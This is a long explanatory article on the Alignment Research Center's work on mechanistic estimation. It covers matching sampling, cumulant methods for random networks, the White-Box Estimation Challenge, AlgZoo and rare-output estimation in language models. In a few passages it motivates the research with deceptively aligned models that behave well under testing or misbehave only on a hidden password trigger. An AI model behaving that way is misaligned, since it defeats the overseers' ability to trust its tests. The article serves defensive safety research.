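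ARC closes the loophole by asking many questions instead of one. It splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. In a chess program, for example, c might be a position and x the random choices made while playing the game out. Whoever writes π knows the weights but not which context will come up. Then someone draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that c. The error bound becomes

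E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

where E_c is the average over contexts. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 contexts, far too many for π to list the answers. An explanation that helps with most of them has to describe something about how M works.

ARC requires accuracy only on average over c because requiring it for every c would be too demanding. M might run c as a program, and G would then have to handle even the hardest program without any advice about it, since π can't depend on c.

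The limit on the length of π also limits the computation needed to build the explanation during training. ARC argues that the explanation can still fit within this limit, because an object with much more structure than its size could account for would be an "outrageous coincidence."

### What counts as mechanistic

Sampling meets the time limit and the error bound, at least on average over its random draws, so the principle is worth stating only because of its third condition, that the method be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" yet, but it says its opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide research. For now, outsiders have to learn the meaning from examples.

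One of them concerns a function of n random bits. Suppose π contains only a crude argument that the function's average is 0, and an estimator runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2^n, which is about 8 × 10^-29 for n = 100. It counts the 100 outputs it has computed and still uses an average of 0 for the rest, because nothing in π connects them to those 100. If the function does always return 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists, but G can't give 1 as its estimate until it has that explanation.

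Mike Winer of ARC describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Opinion polls rely on that assumption, but the rule is wanted here because deceptive alignment would make a model's good test results poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Winer applies the rule to single neurons and to complicated objects derived from a model, as well as to the model as a whole.

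Winer gives an example in which an estimate that barely responds to samples is more accurate than the sampling estimate. Each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score, which is in fact very close to 0. Suppose someone factors 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator uses the default assumptions that the scores average 0 and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore counts each unfactored number as 0, divides 40 by 2^30, and gives about 0.00000004.

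Choosing the 1,000 numbers at random did not break the rule, because an estimator may use randomness to decide what to examine, as long as it doesn't take what it examined to represent the rest. The estimator can still be badly wrong. It presumes that the scores average out to 0 and that they are unrelated to each other, and mathematicians have proved only the first. If the scores turned out to be related, ARC would expect to find an argument that showed how, and to add it to π.

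A last example shows why the principle is limited to matching sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first 10. There are 1,024 patterns of those bits, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49 percent of them instead of half. The explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. It shouldn't include the 49 percent figure, which has no reason behind it, so G has to compute that figure by checking the patterns.

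With enough time to check all 1,024, G gets the exact answer, while sampling still has some error. With time for only 512, G checks those and guesses that the rest split evenly. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, against 0.00049 for 512 random samples. This fourfold improvement is far smaller than the gap between three million runs and 10^18. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will easily beat it where there is a lot of structure to exploit, as ARC expects there is in trained networks, but the principle doesn't imply this.

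### One case that contains all the others

A universal Turing machine is a program that can run any other program. If M is a universal machine, the "weights" θ are the code of the program it runs. ARC stops every program after a million steps so that running time isn't a concern. If the principle holds for this M, one estimator can handle every program, given a short explanation of each.

A solution to this case would solve every other case, because any network can be written as a program that is longer than its weights only by a fixed amount. To estimate the network's average output, you could give that program and the explanation to the universal estimator.

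The general principle covers any computation whose output has an average, including ciphers and searches for prime numbers, not just neural networks. It is also bold in the version with no explanation, where θ is empty and c is a random program. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but as ε shrinks, the estimates have to converge on the right answer for every program, however intricate. ARC says such an estimator would probably have to search for structure by itself. People who call ARC's problem the narrower one can only be referring to the special cases ARC is working on now.

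Most of ARC's results so far are for entirely random objects. In these cases θ is empty and there is no π, because a random object has no structure to point out. The results therefore test whether deduction can match sampling, but not whether anyone can write a useful explanation.

### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC began by asking for the probability that a random direction x in n-dimensional space makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with each of k random arrows v₁, …, v_k. Each arrow defines a half-space, the set of directions on its side of a flat boundary, so this probability is the fraction of space that lies in all k half-spaces. It is also the probability that k neurons in a one-layer network with random weights are all active at once.

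If the half-spaces were independent, the answer would be 1/2^k. But two arrows that lean the same way have half-spaces that overlap more. To see how a polynomial can capture this, take two arrows of length 1 and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Let h₁(x) be 1 if x is in the first half-space and 0 otherwise, and define h₂ in the same way. For x with bell-curve coordinates, the best straight-line approximation to h₁ is

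h₁(x) ≈ 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π)

where v₁·x measures how far x points along v₁. Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging over x gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π). The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = 0.1, a typical size for random arrows in 100 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.26592 and the exact answer is 0.26594.

With more arrows, ARC's algorithm works through them one at a time, starting with the constant function 1. At each step it multiplies the current polynomial by the next h and replaces the product with its best approximation of degree d or lower. Without this replacement, the description would become more complicated with every arrow. After the last arrow, the algorithm calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly, without having tried a particular x at any stage.

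The degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d ≤ 1/ε². A polynomial of degree d in n variables has roughly n^d coefficients, so this allows about one coefficient for each of the 1/ε² samples that sampling could use. In 100 dimensions, a budget of a million samples allows degree 3. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would be too slow, because the running time grows as 1/ε⁴. ARC reduced this to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs.

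ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems in which the quantity to average is a product of many simple random factors. In random #3-SAT, each factor is a clause such as "a or b or not c," and the task is to estimate how many ways of assigning true and false to the variables satisfy every clause. The algorithm again multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result. To simplify, it uses linear algebra and the known distribution of the remaining factors to identify which features of the current function are likely to affect the final average, then discards the rest.

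ARC says that these methods match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and #3-SAT. They still fall short of sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. In 2025, ARC also listed the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s as solved, but it now says that matching sampling there is trivial because the terms are uncorrelated. An estimator can calculate a few terms and guess zero for the rest, as with the prime factors. On some problems, then, a method can match sampling without any insight.

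### Wide random networks

The most substantial result is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer has n neurons, and each weight is an independent draw from a bell curve. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs. Most of the extensive theory on wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over possible networks.

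Running such a network once takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling with 1/ε² runs takes time proportional to n²/ε². The paper proves that for any fixed number of layers there is an algorithm that reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time

O(n/ε²)

which is faster by a factor of the width. The theorem assumes that the activation function (the simple rule that each neuron applies to its total) is a polynomial, and that ε² is at most of order 1/n², so it covers only fairly accurate estimates. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to other activation functions with more work.

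The algorithm is a refined form of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to some order K. For a wide network, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, and the basic version takes time proportional to n^(K+1). Going up one order therefore takes n times as long and makes the squared error n times smaller. Taking n times as many samples has the same effect on time and squared error, so the basic version only matches sampling. The faster version stores the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller tables, which cuts the time by a factor of n without changing the answer.

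When Wu and colleagues removed the refinements, the error stopped falling with width. The refinements treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately. The covariance between two different neurons is usually about 1/√n, so it shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not. Other cumulants with a repeated neuron are large for the same reason. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found the refinements only because it had set out to beat sampling. The original method is from 2022, so this is some evidence that the more definite goal helped.

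The experiments used ReLU, the standard rule that replaces negative totals with zero. To get the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with under 1/100 of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

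For ARC's purposes, the result on rare events may matter more. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They compared their cumulant method with sampling on a similar budget, enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling fails for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, where it does worse than always answering zero. The cumulant method had a relative error under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tested until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer than the sampling limit.

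These rare events are the far tails of something close to a bell curve, a shape that low-order cumulants describe well. A trained model that misbehaves only when given a particular password would be a different kind of rare event, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would find it.

The estimates also change smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can use them in place of a score measured on examples. Wu and colleagues tried this, calling it mechanistic distillation, by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with comparable computation. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold for random networks, and a network stops being random once training begins. The experiment was a small trial of the last step in Christiano's plan, which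 puts such estimates into the loss function.

The method's most serious limitation is depth. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a multiple of the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. To keep this bound from rising, a network has to get wider as it gets deeper. At width 256 with 8 hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

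The comparison also counts arithmetic operations instead of seconds. Measured by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, because they spend most of their time on steps that involve few of the operations. ARC made no serious attempt to optimize the code and expects that doing so would fix this.

Most importantly, the method depends on the weights being random. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, where random networks are part of the base case and the much harder inductive step is updating the estimate as training changes the weights.

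### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better methods for the same problem. ARC wrote that its own methods break down as networks get deeper and that it was very confident others could improve on them. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and as much AI help as they like. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

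Each entry receives the weights of a random network and must estimate the average activity of its neurons within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd ranks entries by their squared error on the last layer, reduced by up to half for staying under budget. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, kept the width and used 32 layers.

There are no official results yet. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks when it announced the second phase in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In the best available account, the unofficial *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant who goes by jamesrahenry surveyed the public write-ups with help from a language model.

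Among contestants' published methods, improved forms of sampling are ahead of cumulant methods. One contestant found that at width 256, ARC's own third-order method improved on sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. According to the same contestant, errors in the estimated averages neither shrink nor grow as they pass through a layer, so new errors add to old ones through all 32 layers.

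Several of the leading entries are hard to classify. The entry with the lowest published error first does a quick calculation from the weights to sort the neurons into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain, then uses its samples mainly on the uncertain ones. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses no randomness. It runs every network on the same fixed set of input directions, spaced so evenly that averaging over them gives the exact answer for any polynomial of degree 5 or less. It scored 4.2 times better than the contest's ordinary sampling reference on the 50 public networks. It probably still counts as sampling under Winer's rule, because it relies on the inputs it tried to represent all the others.

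This counts against ARC's expectation about the best methods, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any way of estimating an average, and there is a short argument that the principle nearly implies this. A sophisticated sampler is itself a program that takes random bits and returns an estimate, so it can serve as M. Its average output is the quantity we want, and its variance is low because the sampler is good. Applying the principle to this M with ε = 1 implies that a mechanistic estimator can do as well in about the time of a single run. Yet for networks this deep, nobody has published a mechanistic method that matches sophisticated samplers.

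The published methods may also be far from the best. In the census, the lowest errors on the leaderboard are a few billionths, roughly a hundred times smaller than the lowest in any write-up, and none of the leaders had explained their methods. Some entries may do worse on new networks than their public scores suggest. A forum post, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, describes an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggests that its creators had tuned it to the networks they could see. The re-evaluation on new networks should expose such entries.

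In addition to the prizes for score, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. ARC awards this money at its own discretion and says it is most interested in mechanistic methods, and less interested in those that depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

Phase 2 closes on October 17, 2026. Its networks have width 1,024 and 16 hidden layers, so the ratio of depth to width is 1/64, compared with 1/8 in Phase 1. ARC's successful tests with 4 hidden layers and width 256 also had a ratio of 1/64. If the conjectured error bound is right, cumulant methods should do much better in this round, although higher-order cumulants take a lot of computation to track at that width. One entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines a form of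 covariance propagation, weighted 0.75, with sampling, weighted 0.25. It scored about 25 percent better than its baseline on 100 public networks and used less than a tenth of the computing budget.

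## How much of a trained network can be explained so far?

ARC's contest uses random networks because they are the tractable case. According to AIcrowd's contest page, developing methods for trained networks is the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard." ARC says in its post on wide random networks that its methods will be useful in practice only if they can handle trained networks.

### How training makes high-order correlations matter

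Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their high-order cumulants are small enough for the estimator to ignore, but training can make some of these cumulants very large.

Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each an independent draw from a bell curve, and just before its last activation it has computed

f = a₁(x₁² − 1) + a₂(x₂² − 1) + … + a₁₀₀(x₁₀₀² − 1)

With enough random neurons in one layer, the next layer can approximate any function of this form, and its weights determine the numbers a₁ to a₁₀₀. For k of 2 or more, the kth cumulant of f is

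2^(k−1) × (k−1)! × (a₁^k + a₂^k + … + a₁₀₀^k)

The table compares two versions of f, both scaled to have a variance of 1. In one, all the a's are equal. In the other, every a except a₁ is zero.

| Cumulant of f | Spread over 100 inputs | Concentrated on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Second (variance) | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 12 |
| Fifth | 0.07 | 68 |
| Sixth | 0.05 | 480 |

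An estimator that sets every cumulant above the fourth to zero loses little in the middle column, but it discards the largest numbers in the last column. Treating f as normally distributed is even worse. A normal variable with this mean and variance exceeds 3 about 0.13 percent of the time, while the concentrated f does so about 2.2 percent of the time.

The concentrated version is still very simple. Anyone who knows that f depends only on x₁ can work out its whole distribution in a line or two. The estimator needs only that fact, which the explanation π is meant to supply. Random weights almost never concentrate on one input like this, but gradient descent will concentrate them whenever doing so lowers the loss.

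### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC made its first serious attempt at trained networks in 2025, on a problem much like this example. The network has a very wide first layer with random weights. Gradient descent trains only the second layer, which combines the first layer's neurons into a single number f, and a final activation turns f into the output. ARC wants to estimate the average output as accurately as sampling does, even for the worst possible second-layer weights. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, for the reason just given.

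ARC's approach is to describe f directly as a polynomial in the inputs. It stores the coefficients in tables, one for each degree. The degree-2 table has a row and a column for every input, the degree-3 table has three indices, and so on. ARC has a formula that gives each cumulant of f as a sum over the ways of joining copies of these tables together. The example above needs only the degree-2 table. If A is that table, with a₁ to a₁₀₀ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the third cumulant is

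8 × the sum of A_ij × A_jk × A_ki over all i, j and k

which is three copies of A joined in a triangle. Knowing the cumulants of f, ARC could then estimate the average output.

The tables are the advice π, and they fit within its allowed length as long as the competing sampler makes fewer runs than the first layer has neurons. ARC also believes it could find the tables in practice. It has a version of the matching sampling principle in which a second program tracks the network's training and builds π along the way, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. For this network, the second program would learn the tables in parallel with gradient descent.

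The unfinished step is computing the sum. A polynomial with terms of every degree has infinitely many tables, which can be joined in infinitely many ways. If the first layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. If the layer is only large, ARC needs faster ways to multiply the tables together and a way to recognize which combinations are too small to matter. In 2025, ARC reported substantial partial progress on this, but it expected the finished algorithm to be complicated and did not know whether it would be faster or slower than sampling in practice.

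ARC acknowledges that even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, in which the network has one hidden layer, only half of it is trained, and the inputs are drawn from a bell curve. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained multilayer perceptrons as a key open challenge. They suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured component, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random remainder, which cumulant methods might then handle. In a related idea from ARC, π describes a more structured probability distribution that the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn from. The better this distribution fits, the more it compresses the weights. Wu and colleagues think finding the structure will probably require access to the whole course of training, and they leave the details to future work.

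### AlgZoo: trained networks small enough to take apart

ARC has also tried to explain very small trained networks by hand. Notes from the Alignment Research Center (2024) outline a way to estimate the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. The estimator calculates a separate accuracy for each of the 64 possible answers, then averages them, weighted by how likely each answer is.

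In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which it trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These recurrent networks read the list one number at a time and keep a small memory, which they update with the same weights at every step. A network with d memory neurons that reads a list of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights.

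ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Before any analysis, the estimate for a network that chooses among ten positions would be 10 percent, which is already mechanistic but very poor.

The smallest of these networks that ARC discusses has two memory neurons, reads two numbers, and has 10 weights. For two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's analysis led it to a hand-built version that is always right, which is easier to follow than the trained one. Call the memory neurons p and q, both starting at zero. After reading a number x, the network updates them to

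new p = ReLU(x − p + q)
new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

where ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The score for the first position is p − q and the score for the second is q − p. Given 3 and then 5, the memory goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is. In general, p − q after two steps is the second number minus the first, so the higher score always goes to the smaller number.

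The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and once you know which are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. So the possible inputs x₀ and x₁ divide into six wedges around the origin, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

for some positive a₀ and a₁. The correct rule is that this should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the wedges, ARC can prove that the network gets this right by checking which of a₀ and a₁ is bigger. For example, if x₁ is the larger of two positive numbers, the difference is certainly negative when a₁ is bigger than a₀.

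The other two wedges contain the line where x₀ equals x₁. Here a₀ and a₁ need to be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The network is wrong only for inputs between its line and the true one, and these make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

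The analysis took only a handful of operations, while a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy this well. The analysis also does well on surprise accounting, with a total surprise of around 40 bits, more than half of which comes from the two near-matches. ARC thinks choosing the weights plausibly took that much optimization, so it is fairly comfortable calling the analysis a full understanding.

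However, the method is close to checking every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially as the calculation gets deeper. The next network ARC studied has four memory neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC kept the number of cases down by using approximate symmetries in the weights. It wrote two estimates, which differ in how many of these symmetries they use and how much computation they need. Both estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis also made it possible to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

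### The 432-weight network

With 16 memory neurons and lists of ten numbers, the network has 432 weights and is right 95.3 percent of the time. This network has too many cases to check, so ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions.

It found that two of them, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far while taking almost no input from the rest of the network. Their updates are approximately

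new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Given 3, 1 and 5, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). At every step, n₂ is the largest of the earlier numbers, and n₄ is how far the latest number exceeds n₂, or 0 if it doesn't.

Three more neurons build on this pair. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the second-to-last, minus the latest number. Another does the same but leaves out the third-to-last. Quantities like these help with the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that calculates all ten of these maximums and is right 99 percent of the time, but it needs 22 memory neurons, while the trained network uses 16.

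Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections and no obvious function. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. It also ignored the errors in its approximations, which get larger for the more complicated neurons. So ARC knows something about how the network works but can't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well enough.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be "a major research breakthrough." The network has only 432 weights, but its small size also makes sampling fast. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about three million, which a laptop can do in a small fraction of a second. The result is typically within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. A mechanistic method has to do as well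 with the same three million multiplications. ARC also wants the error averaged over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or by training again from different random starting points, so a method can't succeed by luck on one network.

ARC expects that a solution would have to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the case-checking ARC used on the smaller networks, and that a program would have to do most of this work.

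ARC posed this network as an open challenge, and at least one outsider, Martin Keane, has published an attempt with code. He found that the network's memory traces a spiral as it reads the list, and that the final position along the spiral indicates where the second-largest number was. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest number comes first or second. He also worked out which neurons are on at each step when a list contains only two nonzero numbers, which reduces the network to a linear calculation for each pair of positions.

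Someone replied in the discussion that Keane seemed to be getting close, but still had to turn his account into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in experiments. His later write-up goes further in this direction, though he wasn't sure it was what ARC had asked for. When he set every number except the largest two to zero, the network was right 100 percent of the time, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. His simplified lists leave those numbers out, but an estimate of 95.3 percent still has to account for their interference.

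### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC has also tried estimating the behavior of real language models without first explaining them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The input is a string of random tokens (words and word fragments), and the task is to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token is a particular, very unlikely one.

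They used eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, Spanish text fragments and Python code. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

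Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. For example, an output might appear only when two particular tokens are both present, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so its true probability is one in a million. If you raise both chances to 1 in 10, the output appears once in every 100 runs on average. Each appearance should count for 1/10,000, because inputs with both tokens are now 10,000 times more common than before. The average is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton chose which tokens to make more common using the model's gradients, which show roughly how the target's score would change if a token in the input changed. One method adjusts each position separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs and so can find combinations of tokens.

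The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal activity or its scores, and extrapolate, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one assumes the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence. It splits the activity just before the model's final step into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target and one containing everything else. It then pairs each sample's first part with every sample's second part, as if the two parts were independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to detect events as rare as one in a billion.

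Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD on average. QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The version that adjusts positions separately did better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in methods like QLD, because a deceptively aligned model might misbehave only on inputs that nobody can find. Importance sampling works only if you can find inputs that cause the rare output, so training a model to lower such an estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output,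 but treating the outputs as random makes the probability easy to estimate, at 1 in 2^256.

The experiment has two main limitations, both noted in the paper. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in real text, and the target was a single token. Developers could filter out a single unwanted token, but the behavior they worry about would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

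Later work suggests that the ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of their methods often gave. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real application. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

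They also introduce a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a large set of activations, the lists of numbers inside the model just before its final step. It discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them typical of the model. It then repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If each stage keeps half of the activations, 30 stages correspond to a probability of about one in a billion.

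On the same three models, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. So the advantage of importance sampling in 2024 was not a general result. But the new method is not a mechanistic estimate, because it learns what typical activations look like by running the model. It fits these activations with a formula that treats their coordinates as independent, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to this formula.

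Other researchers have studied more realistic behavior. According to Parulekar and Liu, one group uses tests much smaller in scale than deployment to forecast how often rare failures will occur once a model is deployed. Another estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question by steering it toward such answers and then correcting for the steering. ARC turned to theory, and a talk on its work, *Low probability estimation*, presents the matching sampling principle as a theoretical statement of what ARC hopes to achieve on this problem.

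### How far these networks are from frontier models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as well as sampling does, and the largest current models have more than two billion times as many weights. ARC writes that understanding a few hundred weights will probably have to become pretty easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions. Ordinary language models can easily do the AlgZoo networks' tasks, so a full explanation of a language model would have to cover behavior like theirs and much more. The rare-output experiments used far larger models than AlgZoo, with about 25 million weights just in the table that turns a model's final activity into scores, but those experiments didn't require an explanation of the model.

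The number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to explain, as ARC's own results show.

| Network | Weights | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, second-largest of 2 | 10 | Much cheaper than sampling |
| Trained, second-largest of 3 | 32 | Roughly matches sampling |
| Trained, second-largest of 10 | 432 | Does not match sampling |
| Random, width 256, 4 hidden layers | 327,680 | Beats sampling, often by a factor of 10 to 100 |

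The random network has about 760 times as many weights as the trained one that ARC hasn't been able to explain. Training is probably not the only reason the smaller network is harder. It has 432 weights and is narrow, a case that is unsolved even for random weights, and it uses the same weights at every step. In 2025, ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than the random networks it had solved, because reusing weights lets interesting structure arise by chance. A wide trained network that doesn't reuse its weights might be easier to explain than the one in AlgZoo, despite being larger.

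The gap in size would also matter less if a program could write the explanations. ARC wants an algorithm that builds explanations alongside gradient descent, which works the same way on 32 weights as on a trillion. ARC describes the AlgZoo analyses as mainly a warm-up for this. But people found those explanations by hand, so they are little evidence that such an algorithm exists.

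## Does every surprising behavior have an explanation that can be found?

ARC's plan depends on two claims that its results so far can't establish. Christiano calls them bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. He considers the first very likely and gives the second less than even odds. The first could be true and the second false, because a short explanation might exist that no practical search would find.

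### The no-coincidence principle

Christiano's evidence for the first bet is the record of mathematics and physics. He says that when people have found surprising behavior there, in essentially every case they have eventually understood it well enough to derive roughly the right numbers. For example, someone might simulate billiard balls and find that they favor one side of the table, or write a search program that should solve 1 percent of some random puzzles and see it solve 99 percent.

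The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the term "no-coincidence principle" for the idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Suppose that 3 made up 11 percent of the first million digits of π instead of 10 percent. That would be 10,000 threes too many, when chance usually accounts for a few hundred, and mathematicians would look for a reason. The reason wouldn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic account of why, but their only proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

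Gowers's principle is different from induction. Someone who extrapolated from the first million digits would expect the surplus of threes to continue. If it continued for no reason, that prediction would be right even though the principle was wrong.

### An exact version for circuits

In 2025, Eric Neyman published a formal version, which ARC had worked out two years earlier, in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backward, so that no two inputs give the same output. The circuit C reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a program V, which reads a circuit C and a string π and then accepts or rejects, such that:

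1. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of C.
2. For every C that has property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
3. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P is the coincidence, and π is the reason for it. To see how great a coincidence it would be, suppose that a deep random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the possible strings, as many researchers believe. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of an output that does too. The chance that none of them has such an output is about

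(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should have outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n three-bit gates. For n = 20 there are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits, so it is very unlikely that even one of them has property P by chance.

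But some circuits do have property P. If a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The shuffling calculation fails here because the circuit has an obvious structure. The conjecture is roughly that every circuit with property P has some structure that π can describe.

V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n strings matter, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of violating P, so the circuit has property P about 37 percent of the time. V has to accept every circuit in this family that has P, and because it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, it may have to accept the whole family. This is allowed as long as families like this one make up less than 1 percent of random circuits.

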